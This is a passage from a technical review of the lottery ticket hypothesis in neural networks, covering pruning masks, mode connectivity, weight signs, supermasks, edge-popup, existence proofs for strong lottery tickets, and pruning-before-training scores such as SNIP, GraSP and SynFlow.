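A mask limits which weight settings training can reach. In a network with three weights, the mask 1, 1, 0 fixes the third weight at zero, so training can move only within a plane. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Paul, Chen and colleagues, 2022) showed that pruning succeeds when the space the mask allows still crosses the low-error region around the current solution. The paper defines this region as all the weight settings that are about as accurate as that solution and connected to it by a straight line with no barrier of higher error.

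In experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the solutions from two consecutive pruning rounds at higher sparsities were linearly connected if and only if both matched the dense network's accuracy. When pruning failed, an error barrier appeared between them. The mask therefore identifies which weights to keep in the rewound network so that training can still reach a good solution.

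The mask doesn't specify where in that smaller space the solution lies, so training still has to find it. To test how sensitive this search is to the starting weights, Paul and colleagues moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance as a round of pruning moves them. At every sparsity where pruning succeeded, training returned to the same region.

They also estimated how many weights a single round can safely remove. Suppose D weights remain and pruning moves the network a distance R from its solution. Let rᵢ be the distance that the weights can move along the i-th independent direction before the error rises too far. If the region is roughly bowl-shaped, a randomly oriented space will probably cross it when its number of dimensions exceeds

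d* = D − Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

If every rᵢ equals R, d* is D/2, so a random half of the dimensions would be just about enough. If every rᵢ is three times R, d* is D/10, so a random tenth would be just about enough. Real networks have some steep directions and many flat ones. The formula predicted fairly well when random pruning would fail. Removing the smallest weights worked slightly better than random pruning, because those weights tend to lie along flatter directions. The region became steeper as pruning went on, which explains why removing many weights at once does more damage than removing them in small steps.

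A huge number of masks can thus reach the same flat region. The number of masks that work may be a better measure of how flat the region is than of how many solutions the network has.

On ImageNet, Paul and colleagues found that each matching solution connected to the next, but a barrier separated the earliest from the latest, so the solutions did not all connect to one another. Adnan and colleagues attribute this barrier to weight averaging, which shrinks the variation in the neurons' activity. When they rescaled the activity in the averaged networks, the barrier between the dense network and its pruned versions stayed low up to 90% sparsity. Their test is more lenient, however, because it corrects each averaged network before measuring its error.

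### Swapping two neurons

Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have a barrier between them. Take a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the first neuron is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so f(x) = |x|. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, which also computes |x|. But halfway along the line between these two settings, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input instead of |x|.

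Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't change the function a network computes, as long as each neuron keeps its connections. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, so the LeNet with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons has 300! × 100! equivalent orderings, a number with 773 digits. A loss barrier between two separately trained networks could therefore mean that they learned different functions, or that they learned the same function with their neurons in a different order.

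The example also shows how a mask can fail on new starting weights. Suppose the task changes to computing max(0, x), which needs only a neuron with a positive weight. Pruning the first network gives the mask 1, 0. In the swapped network, that mask keeps the neuron that responds to negative inputs and deletes the useful one, so the right mask is 0, 1.

Adnan and colleagues corrected for this in real networks by rearranging the masks, with more success in some networks than in others. The table compares networks at 90% sparsity, with weights rewound to epoch 25. The last column is the share of the accuracy gap that rearranging the mask closed.

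| Network | Ticket with its own weights | Other network, original mask | Other network, rearranged mask | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.43% | 88.78% | 89.97% | 45% |
| ResNet20, 16 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 96.19% | 95.66% | 96.11% | 85% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 90.91% | 89.80% | 90.76% | 86% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 70.74% | 64.77% | 66.37% | 27% |

The wide ResNet20 showed a larger recovery, which is consistent with its neurons being better paired. On ImageNet, Adnan and colleagues used only a small part of the training set to pair the neurons, and a clear barrier remained between the dense networks after matching. The small recovery on ImageNet could reflect poor pairing or real differences between the networks. The rearranged mask also needs some dense training first. When the standard ResNet20 was reset to its starting weights, the rearranged mask gained only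 0.12 points over the original mask.

### The signs of the weights

In the two-neuron example, the sign of each weight determines which inputs the neuron responds to. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) was the first to report that when researchers redraw the sizes of a ticket's weights, the ticket needs to keep only the original signs. Later work showed that training often has to find the useful signs.

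Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, proved why a sparse network can have trouble finding them. They studied a single neuron with an input weight w and an output weight a, which has to learn the function max(0, x):

f(x) = a · max(0, wx)

The two weights start equally far from zero, and training succeeds for only one of the four combinations of signs, when both are positive. If w is negative, the neuron responds only to negative inputs, for which the correct output is zero, so training shrinks both weights towards zero. If w is positive and a is negative, the output has the wrong sign. Training pushes a up towards zero, but it also shrinks w, and both weights get stuck at zero.

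Extra inputs can keep the neuron from getting stuck when w is negative and a is positive. Their weights keep it responding to some positive values of x, which lets w cross zero. Pruning can then remove the extra inputs, but if the next round resets w to its negative starting value, the sparse neuron gets stuck. Learning rate rewinding avoids this by leaving the surviving weights at their trained values and restarting only the learning rate schedule. With this method, two of the four combinations succeed, compared with one when the weights are reset.

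Gadhikar and Burkholz found a similar pattern in ResNets. With learning rate rewinding, most signs settled in the early rounds of pruning, while many weights were still available. With ordinary rewinding, signs kept flipping between rounds. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they then used the mask and signs from learning rate rewinding in ordinary rewinding. This made ordinary rewinding perform as well as learning rate rewinding, even though the sizes of the weights still went back to their earlier values each time.

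Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues later ran a larger test in *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025). They took masks with 90% sparsity from three methods that make a ResNet50 sparse during training, then retrained the masked networks on ImageNet, starting from different parts of what the first run had learned.

| Starting weights for retraining | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy of the original sparse network) | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
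| Final signs, random sizes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Signs from epoch 10, random sizes | 73.97% | 73.32% | 71.7% |
| Final sizes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Fully random | 70.6% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

The final signs recovered all of the accuracy, while the sizes improved little on a random start. About half the signs had flipped since the beginning of the first run, which suggests that, at least in this setting, the signs of the untrained network held almost no information about the solution.

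Gadhikar and colleagues then tried to find good signs for sparse networks without dense training. Their method, Sign-In, replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers, which changes how fast the weight moves near zero. In the one-neuron problem, Sign-In can make training succeed when a is negative and w is positive, which extra inputs can't do. But they proved that no continuous change of this kind can make training succeed when w is negative, because w would have to pass through zero, where the neuron outputs zero and neither weight receives a gradient.

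With a random mask on ImageNet, Sign-In raised accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%, still well below the 74.68% of the best method that starts with dense training. Extra weights during training therefore give a network ways to reach good weight signs that a sparse network lacks, which is a different advantage from containing more finished candidate solutions.

Oh and colleagues linked the signs of the weights to the low-error region. They took a sparse network produced by learning rate rewinding and randomized the sizes of its weights, but kept the signs and the trained settings of its normalization layers, which rescale the neurons' activity. The network then trained to a solution linearly connected to the original one. Resetting the normalization layers broke the connection, which may explain why an earlier study found that signs alone were not enough. Oh and colleagues removed this dependence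 by randomly mixing the trained and initial normalization settings throughout training.

### How far this favors a single solution

There is strong evidence that tickets from one trained network are redundant parameterizations of the same solution rather than separate hypotheses. They return to the region of the solution that supplied their mask, give similar answers, and still work after large changes to the sizes of their weights.

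The case is weaker for networks trained separately. Adnan and colleagues compared predictions on CIFAR-10 and found that five runs of one ticket disagreed on 3.5% of the images. Networks with rearranged masks and new starting weights disagreed on 10.7%, slightly more than the 9.3% for separately pruned networks. Matching the neurons therefore lets a mask be used in another network, but the resulting functions still differ. Combining five of the rearranged networks raised accuracy from 89.38% to 91.75%. Combining five runs of the ticket gave 91.43%, although each run was more accurate by itself than a rearranged network.

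These differences may not be evidence of rival hypotheses. The predictions of less accurate networks can differ on more inputs, and an ensemble gains accuracy by averaging out random errors as well as by combining different rules. Evci et al. and Adnan et al. both compared predictions only on ordinary test images, not on inputs unlike the training data.

It is also doubtful that a mask can isolate a hypothesis. In the small logical networks of *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, the code for each clause is spread over many weights. Removing some weights changes the whole pattern of codes instead of deleting only a few codes. If larger networks work this way, two masks can keep different weights without selecting different hypotheses.

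### Rivals before the copies become stable

Someone who believes in competing hypotheses can reply that all these experiments test for competition too late. Masks come from the end of training, when any competition would be over, so tickets would lead back to the winning solution even if there had been others earlier. Before a network becomes stable, which takes a fifth of training for ResNet-50, different data orders can still lead it to unconnected solutions. The dense network may have held several competing solutions during that time, and which one remained may have depended on chance.

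Paul and colleagues found some evidence that several outcomes were possible. In the first rounds of pruning, the dense solution and the next one were sometimes unconnected, though both were accurate. They attribute this to the many good solutions still available to a network that keeps 80% of its weights. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) cites a proof that models which cannot be linearly connected are "mechanistically dissimilar", meaning they reach their answers in different ways. As the swapped |x| networks show, anyone making such a claim has to allow for reordered neurons. Adnan and colleagues work from a stronger conjecture, that all solutions found by SGD would lie in one connected region if their neurons were put in the right order. If that is true, many of the solutions that seem to compete are the same solution with its neurons in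 a different order.

Even if the outcomes do differ, they occur in separate training runs, like the functions that Mingard and colleagues counted. A network at step 0 could train to several different outcomes while computing only one function, which performs poorly. Supporting the reply therefore requires evidence of competing solutions inside a single network before that network becomes stable.

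Researchers could use the barrier to decide where to look for competing solutions. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* measures the barrier separately for each training example early in training, to choose examples for the dense phase before pruning. Mixing two copies hurts performance most on the examples with the highest barriers, so the copies may have begun to learn different things on those examples. Researchers can search more directly for competition early in training in small networks trained on modular addition, because they can identify the parts of those networks.

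## Working subnetworks inside untrained networks

If a network held rival solutions before training, they would have to be in its random starting weights. An untrained network classifies images no better than guessing, but in 2019 two groups of researchers found masks that make such a network classify images well, with every kept weight still at its starting value. In 2020, three papers proved that a large enough random network contains a close approximation of any smaller network. Unlike winning tickets, which still have to be trained, these subnetworks can already perform their task, so they look more like finished solutions that training could choose between.

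### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues discovered the effect while studying why pruning works when it sets the removed weights to zero. When they froze the removed weights at their starting values instead, the sparse networks did worse except at high sparsity. They reasoned that zero might be a good value because most of the removed weights had been shrinking towards it during training. When they set only the shrinking weights to zero and froze the other removed weights at their starting values, the networks did as well as ordinary tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the weights that had grown did worse than zeroing the same number at random. On this account, applying a mask partly trains the network, because it moves many weights in the direction training would have moved them.

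Zhou and colleagues then applied masks to untrained networks. On MNIST, their untrained network scored about 10%, and a random mask did not help. A mask that kept the weights with the largest magnitudes after training raised the untrained network's accuracy to nearly 40%. A stricter rule, which kept only weights that ended large and still had their original sign, reached 79% on MNIST and 24% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Replacing each kept weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to 86% and 41%. They called any mask that raises an untrained network's accuracy above chance a supermask.

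Those masks came from a trained network, so they carried information from the end of training back to the beginning. Zhou and colleagues also learned masks directly. They gave each weight a trainable number and converted it into a probability of keeping that weight. At every step, they drew a random mask from these probabilities. SGD adjusted the probabilities but not the weights. In some runs they also scaled up the kept weights to make up for the missing ones. The table gives the best test accuracies.

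| Network | Mask from a rule, original weights | Mask from a rule, constant weights | Learned mask, original weights | Learned mask, constant weights, scaled up | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, MNIST | 79.3% | 86.3% | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Conv-2, CIFAR-10 | 22.3% | 37.4% | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Conv-4, CIFAR-10 | 23.7% | 39.7% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Conv-6, CIFAR-10 | 24.0% | 41.0% | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

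The learned masks matched the accuracy of ordinary training on the digits and came within about three percentage points of it on the photographs. But only the weights were untrained. The masks were learned from labelled images, using up to 2,000 steps of SGD to adjust one number per weight, so the search had as many adjustable numbers as ordinary training.

### Edge-popup

Sampling a new mask at every step makes the search noisy, because the algorithm almost never tests the same subnetwork twice. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed the sampling. Their algorithm, edge-popup, works as follows:

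1. Give every weight a random value, which never changes, and a separate score.
2. In each layer, keep the weights whose scores are in the top k% and set the others to zero.
3. Run a batch of training images through this subnetwork and calculate how the loss would change with the input to each neuron.
4. Update the score of every weight, including the removed ones.
5. Repeat from step 2.

For a weight w that connects neuron u to neuron v, the update is

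s ← s − α g z w

Here s is the score, α is the learning rate, z is the output of neuron u, and g is the rate at which the loss rises with the input to neuron v. The product zw is what the connection adds to that input, or would add if the mask kept it. If adding zw would lower the loss, the connection's score rises, and a removed connection can eventually "pop up" into the subnetwork again. Ramanujan and colleagues proved that when one connection replaces another into the same neuron, the loss on that batch falls, as long as the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the subnetwork stays the same.

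On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks were most accurate when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights. Ramanujan and colleagues explain that the search has the most possible masks to choose from when half the weights remain. Widening the networks improved accuracy even when the number of kept weights stayed fixed. In a sufficiently wide Conv-6, a subnetwork with half of the random weights was as accurate as the whole network was after ordinary training.

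The ImageNet experiments kept 30% of the weights and tested two ways of choosing starting values. One drew them from the usual normal distribution, and the other gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude and a random sign.

| Network | Weights kept | Bell-curve weights | Equal sizes, random signs | Whole network, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.6 million | 61.71% | 68.6% | 76.1% |
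| ResNet-101 | 13 million | 66.15% | 72.3% | not reported |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | 67.95% | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The best subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. But it came from a network more than three times that size, which scores nearly five percentage points higher when trained normally. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of ImageNet, for which networks of practical size have less spare capacity.

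The networks whose weights have equal sizes and random signs are the more informative case. Those weights contain no information about photographs, so a subnetwork with 73.3% accuracy does better than guessing only because of which weights the search kept.

### The first existence theorem

Ramanujan and colleagues conjectured that a large enough random network always contains a subnetwork that performs about as well as a trained network. This became known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Their supporting argument was rough. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. But subnetworks share weights, so they aren't independent, as the formula assumes, and the argument doesn't show how large the network must be.

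Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof. They begin with a target network F, which has l layers of up to d neurons each. The random network G has 2l layers and weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If G is wide enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask m satisfies

|F(x) − G(x; m)| ≤ ε for every input x of length at most 1

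The proof covers fully connected networks whose neurons output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No layer of the target network may lengthen the vectors that pass through it, and each weight into a neuron with n inputs may be at most 1/√n in absolute value. The result holds for any error tolerance ε and failure probability δ above zero, but smaller values require a wider random network.

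Malach and colleagues imitate each target weight with two neurons in an extra hidden layer, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. They draw random neurons until two have nearly the right values, and the mask deletes the rest. Close matches are rare, so the number of neurons grows quickly with the accuracy required. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) gives the width needed for this construction as roughly d⁵l²/ε². The finished subnetwork is much smaller, with only a constant factor more weights than the target.

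### Adding random numbers together

A far smaller random network is enough if several random weights can together approximate one target weight. Suppose the target weight is 0.45 and the random weights are 0.62, −0.35, 0.18 and 0.41. The closest single weight, 0.41, is off by 0.04. The first three add up to exactly 0.45, so the mask 1, 1, 1, 0 reproduces the target.

Twenty weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, subsets. Each weight is in half of the subsets, and its square averages 1/3, so it adds 1/6 to the variance of a subset's sum. The total variance is 10/3, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.83. A bell curve with that spread has a height of about 0.22 at zero, so near zero there are about 229,000 sums per unit of length, or one every four millionths on average. It would take about 460,000 single random weights to get the same spacing.

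Each additional weight doubles the number of subsets and cuts the gap nearly in half. The number of weights needed for accuracy ε therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The average gap doesn't guarantee that every target has a subset nearby, but a theorem that George Lueker proved in 1998 does. As Pensia and colleagues state it, if the number of weights n satisfies

n ≥ C log(2 / min(ε, δ))

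for some constant C, then with probability at least 1 − δ every number between −½ and ½ is within ε of the sum of some subset. One draw of random weights therefore serves all targets in that range.

Pensia and colleagues use this theorem to build a network in four stages:

1. **One weight.** To imitate multiplication by w, put a row of hidden neurons between the input x and the output. Neuron i has a random input weight aᵢ and a random output weight bᵢ. When x is positive, only neurons with positive aᵢ are active, and each contributes aᵢbᵢx. The mask keeps a subset whose products aᵢbᵢ add up to nearly w. A second subset, with negative aᵢ, does the same job for negative x.
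2. **One neuron.** Repeat this for each of the neuron's inputs and add the results.
3. **One layer.** Every neuron in the target layer uses the same hidden neurons, but its own mask on their output weights.
4. **The whole network.** Stack the imitated layers. Each target layer takes up two random layers, which is why the depth doubles, and the error stays under control because no target layer lengthens the vectors that pass through it.

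They tried the method on a trained digit classifier with 397,000 weights and 97.19% test accuracy. For each weight, they drew about 21 random coefficients and used an optimization program to find the best subset. The resulting network had the same test accuracy and used about 3.7 million coefficients. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The program needed the trained weights as its targets, so the network had to be trained first.

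### How large the random network has to be

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently reached a logarithmic bound in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*. Their construction resembles binary notation, in which 0.625 is ½ + ⅛. They draw the random weights from a distribution that makes values near ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on about equally common, and the mask then selects pieces that add up to approximately each target weight. Because the pieces are inexact, successive sizes differ by a factor of 3/2 instead of 2, so that their ranges overlap. Their proof also drops the restriction that layers may not lengthen vectors, but it requires a larger random network.

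The table ignores constants and minor logarithmic factors, and all three theorems double the depth.

| Theorem | Random starting weights | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | uniform | d⁵l²/ε² |
| Orseau and colleagues | concentrated near zero | d² log(dl/ε) |
| Pensia and colleagues | uniform, bell curve and others | d log(dl/ε) |

Orseau and colleagues calculate how many random neurons are needed per target weight for a target with ten layers of 100 neurons, an error tolerance of 0.01 and a failure probability of 1%. The number is 2 × 10¹⁵ under Malach and colleagues' bound and 630 under Orseau and colleagues' bound. Even with logarithmic growth, the random network is very large. It would have about 12.6 billion weights under Orseau and colleagues' bound, compared with 100,000 in the target. Pensia and colleagues' grouping of the neurons removes a further factor of about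 d.

Pensia and colleagues also proved, by counting masks, that their result is close to optimal for networks of fixed depth. Specifying a layer of d × d weights to accuracy ε takes on the order of d² log(1/ε) bits, and a mask provides one bit for each weight in the random network. A random network with fewer weights than that therefore has too few masks to approximate every such layer, whatever distribution its weights come from.

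### Attention layers and coarse weights

The 2020 theorems do not apply to transformers, because their attention layers compare pairs of inputs. Each layer turns one input into a "query" and another into a "key", and the product of the two determines how much the second input influences the first. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025), Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues noticed that only the product of the query and key matrices affects the result. The proof needs two random matrices, which a random attention layer already has, so the theorem for attention requires no extra depth. For inputs of dimension d and H parallel attention heads, the hidden dimension has to be about d log(Hd^(3/2)/ε). The error bound doesn't grow with the length of the input sequence.

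They extended the proof to whole transformers without normalization layers, though the transformers in today's language models have these layers. In a small synthetic test with a single head, the error fell as 0.8e^(−0.06n), where n is the hidden dimension, so it halved about every 12 dimensions added. They also ran edge-popup on GPT-2 models and Wikipedia text. The proof requires larger starting values in the query and key matrices than usual. Making them about 2.8 times larger gave subnetworks with lower loss, approaching that of trained models.

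Another extension limits the precision of the weights, for example to multiples of 1/256. Choosing a subset then becomes a problem about whole numbers, and an exact match is possible. *Quantization vs Pruning* (2025) considers this version and reports that physicists have found a phase transition in it, where a few more numbers can change an exact match from very unlikely to almost certain. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, proved a theorem that covers both exact and approximate matches. It shows that the chance of failure falls exponentially as the random network gets wider, much faster than the previous result for exact matches had shown.

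### Finding the mask

The existence proofs do not give a practical way to find a good mask. Kumar and colleagues note that the target network is used only in the proof and is unknown in practice. Malach and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask. Such an algorithm would also solve the general problem of fitting a two-layer network to data, which computer scientists believe is intractable in the worst case.

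Practical searches therefore rely on gradient methods without guarantees. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) uses gates that can be partly open during the search. Another method, edge-popup, requires choosing in advance what share of weights to keep in each layer, and even a network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million combinations of such shares. *Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by adding a dummy score for every real one and keeping the top half of the combined list, so the number of real weights kept in each layer can vary.

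They compared methods on the clothing pictures of FashionMNIST, using a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons. In every case they applied the mask to the starting weights and did no further training. These are the accuracies at 90% sparsity:

| Source of the mask | Accuracy without weight training |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.9% |
| SNIP, a method for pruning before training | 9.5% |
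| GraSP, another method for pruning before training | 11.3% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | 64.2% |
| Movement pruning, which prunes during training | 76.3% |
| Edge-popup | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring | 78.0% |

At equal sparsity, double-scoring is barely more accurate than edge-popup, so its main advantage is needing less tuning. The difference between the random mask and the others matters more for the question of rival hypotheses. A typical subnetwork is useless, and the working masks came from methods that used the labelled images to choose weights for the finished subnetwork or its training. The masks from SNIP and GraSP, which aim to find subnetworks that train well, did about as well as guessing here.

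### How much of the solution is in the mask

A network with a million weights has about 2^469,000 masks that keep exactly 10% of them, so specifying one of these masks takes about 469,000 bits. The labels of all 60,000 MNIST training images take about 199,000 bits, at log₂ 10 or 3.3 bits each. Such a mask could therefore encode every label with more than half of its capacity left over. Supermasks do more than memorize, since they also classify new images correctly, but they have enough capacity that the starting weights need not contain any part of the solution.

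By the same calculation, specifying which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep in the best ImageNet result takes about 61 million bits. That is nearly five times the information in the 1.28 million training labels, and almost three bits for every weight in the trained ResNet-34 that the subnetwork matched. Zhou and colleagues noted that such a network can be stored as a mask and the seed of a random number generator, and *LotteryCodec* (2025) uses this idea to compress images by searching a random network for a representation of the picture. In both cases the seed is the same size whatever the task, so the task-specific information has to be in the mask.

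A simpler construction shows how little the starting network has to contribute. If each connection in a network design is given two copies, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, a mask can keep the positive copy, the negative copy or neither from each pair. Different masks therefore yield every network of that design with weights of 1, −1 and 0, including networks that solve very different tasks, even though the doubled network has learned nothing about those tasks. Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar extreme case, with on-off weights, and conclude that "Pruning is as hard as learning."

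The theorems also apply equally to good and bad solutions. They cover all targets of a given size at once, whether accurate, useless or, in some arguments about AI safety, deceptive. If the target class contains a network that scores images correctly, it also contains a copy with all the signs in the last layer reversed, which ranks every wrong answer above the right one. The same random network contains subnetworks that approximate both equally closely, so finding the good one is not evidence that the random network was biased toward it.

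A preference for some functions could come from the number of masks that express each one. The theorems guarantee at least one mask for each target, but they don't establish how many there are. If some functions had far more masks than others, a random choice among the masks that fit the training data would favor them, as with the random weight settings that Mingard and colleagues studied. But this redundancy wouldn't give those functions a share of the network's output.

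Malach and colleagues' second result bears on whether these subnetworks exist as units before anyone applies a mask. They showed that if a mask can delete only whole neurons in a network with one hidden layer, using it is equivalent to leaving the hidden neurons random and training only the output weights. Earlier work had shown that such networks can't efficiently imitate even a single simple neuron, because the number of random neurons or the size of the weights would have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Deleting individual weights avoids this limit because it changes what each neuron responds to. The working parts of the subnetwork are therefore mostly new neurons that the mask creates from random connections, and they weren't active in the unmasked network.

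### The other weights

An untrained network that contains a 98% accurate digit classifier is itself only 10% accurate. In experiments by Ramanujan and colleagues, the subnetwork's outputs likewise became random as the share of weights kept approached 100%. The full network contains all of the good subnetwork's connections, but its other connections have a larger effect on the output.

For example, some subset of the 20 random weights adds up to within a few millionths of 0.3, so a mask that keeps only this subset multiplies the input by almost exactly 0.3. Without the mask, the network multiplies the input by the sum of all 20 weights, which is typically about 2.6 in size and can be positive or negative. That sum would be the same if the target were −0.3 or any other number. In the doubled network without a mask, each weight of 1 cancels a weight of −1, so the output is zero for every input.

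In a network with nonlinear neurons, one can't recover the subnetwork's answer by subtracting the contribution of the other weights. Suppose a neuron in the subnetwork computes max(0, x), and the mask has removed a second connection that would add −2x to its input. With that connection restored, the neuron computes max(0, −x). For positive x, it now outputs 0 instead of x, so later layers no longer receive the original value from it.

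A minority hypothesis in a Bayesian mixture has an identifiable share in the output. In the example of the machine that prints 1s, hypothesis A started with a mixture weight of only 0.01, but it moved the forecast from 0.600 to 0.603, and we can calculate A's share from that difference. A subnetwork in an untrained network may also compute its own function and predict well by itself, but it has no identifiable share in the network's output. Finding a mask for one particular function is also weak evidence for competition, because a mask exists for practically every small function.

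A single layer without nonlinear neurons does average its subnetworks. Each weight survives in half of all possible masks, so the average output over all masks is exactly half the output of the full layer. This holds for any weights, trained or random, and every mask has the same share in the average. Training changes the weights, and with them every subnetwork that contains those weights, but it cannot raise one mask's share at the expense of another's. With nonlinear neurons, the equality no longer holds exactly.

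Equal shares would also be too small to be useful. By Sterkenburg's bound, a mixture loses at most −log₂ w bits more than a hypothesis that starts with share w. For any one of the 2^469,000 masks above, that is 469,000 bits. Guessing every MNIST label at random loses only 199,000 bits, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the mixture beats random guessing. Pooling the shares of many masks would help only if they expressed the same function, which would make them redundant copies.

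Zhou and colleagues' method for learning masks comes closest to a real mixture. The weights stay fixed, and the method learns a probability of including each one in the mask. Together, these probabilities give every possible mask a share, and training shifts the shares towards masks that lower the loss. But one probability per weight cannot represent most mixtures. Suppose one solution uses only weights 1 and 2, and another uses only weights 3 and 4. Setting all four probabilities to one half gives each solution a share of 1/16, and the other 14/16 goes to masks that match neither. Zhou and colleagues also had to add these probabilities, which have no equivalent in ordinary training.

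Orseau and colleagues suggest that ordinary gradient descent might still do something similar by driving unneeded weights to zero until a winning ticket remains. Zhou and colleagues' experiments with frozen weights support a limited version of this, since many weights shrink during training and setting them to zero early helps. But a mask can only remove weights, not reverse their signs, and about half the signs flipped during training in Gadhikar and colleagues' ImageNet networks. Those networks therefore did not reach their solutions just by selecting from their starting weights.

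## Pruning before training

If some subnetworks of an untrained network were already better candidates than others, a test might identify them before training. Several groups have tried to develop such a test, mainly because a network that is sparse from the start needs less computation to train. The tests are designed to find subnetworks that will learn well, so even a perfect test would identify good starting points, not subnetworks that already perform the task. A failed test would be less conclusive than a successful one, because good candidates could exist but be hard to recognize.

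### Three scoring rules

The best-known tests score every weight and then remove a fixed share of the weights across the whole network. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed the first such rule for untrained networks. They attached a switch cⱼ to each weight wⱼ, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Turning off each switch in turn would take a separate pass through the data for every weight. They instead calculated how fast the loss L changes as each switch begins to move away from 1, which a single pass provides for all the weights:

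sⱼ = |∂L/∂cⱼ| / Σₖ |∂L/∂cₖ|,  where ∂L/∂cⱼ = wⱼ ∂L/∂wⱼ

SNIP scores each weight once by |wⱼ ∂L/∂wⱼ|, where L is the loss on one batch of about 100 images, and keeps the weights with the highest scores. Edge-popup learns a supermask by adding up the same quantity, without the absolute value, over thousands of steps.

Suppose a network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with starting weights w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.3. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 4 and a correct answer of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The network outputs 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, so its error is 1. The derivatives of the loss are 1 for w₁ and 4 for w₂. Multiplying them by the weights gives 0.8 and 1.2, and dividing by their sum gives SNIP scores of 0.4 and 0.6. At 50% sparsity, SNIP removes w₁, even though it is the larger weight.

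Both connections push the output too high here, and SNIP keeps the one that adds more to the error. Lee and colleagues reason that a connection with a large effect in either direction is worth keeping because training can adjust it. If the correct answer were 5, the error would be −3 and the scores would still be 0.4 and 0.6. With one example and one linear neuron, the correct answer cancels out of the scores. It does affect them in larger networks and batches, but the example shows how little a score of this kind may depend on the task.

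Wang, Zhang and Grosse (2020), in *Picking Winning Tickets Before Training by Preserving Gradient Flow*, objected that an untrained network's loss is no better than chance, so there is little reason to preserve it. Their rule, GraSP, tries to preserve the size of the gradient, because a larger gradient means that the first training step lowers the loss more. Let g be the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each entry of g changes with each weight. A small change δ in the weights changes the squared length of the gradient by about 2δᵀHg. Removing wⱼ means changing it by −wⱼ, so GraSP gives it the score

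Sⱼ = −wⱼ (Hg)ⱼ

and removes the weights with the highest scores. In the two-weight example, the scores are −13.6 and −20.4, so GraSP also removes w₁. If the correct answer were 5, the scores would be 40.8 and 61.2, and GraSP would remove w₂. Losing that connection would move the output further from 5, which makes the gradient larger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger gradient can simply reflect a larger loss, and they smooth the network's predictions to limit the effect.

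SynFlow uses no data. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, replaced every weight with its absolute value, fed the network an input of all ones and summed the outputs to get R. They scored each weight by w ∂R/∂w, which equals the combined strength of all the paths from input to output through that connection. A path's strength is the product of the absolute weights along it. In the example each path is a single connection, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, and SynFlow keeps w₁.

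SynFlow is designed to preserve the total strength of these paths and to avoid layer collapse, in which pruning removes a whole layer and cuts the output off from the input. Tanaka and colleagues proved that when a score is a weight times a derivative, every layer of a simple fully connected network has the same total score. A layer with ten times as many weights therefore has an average score one tenth as high, so a single large cut falls mostly on the biggest layers. SynFlow prunes in 100 small steps and recalculates the scores each time, so the scores of the remaining weights rise as a layer shrinks.

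### The gap with pruning after training

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared the three rules with magnitude pruning done either before or after training. For each method, the researchers made the mask without retraining between cuts, then trained the sparse network for the full schedule. The table gives the highest sparsity at which a sparse network still matched the dense network's accuracy.

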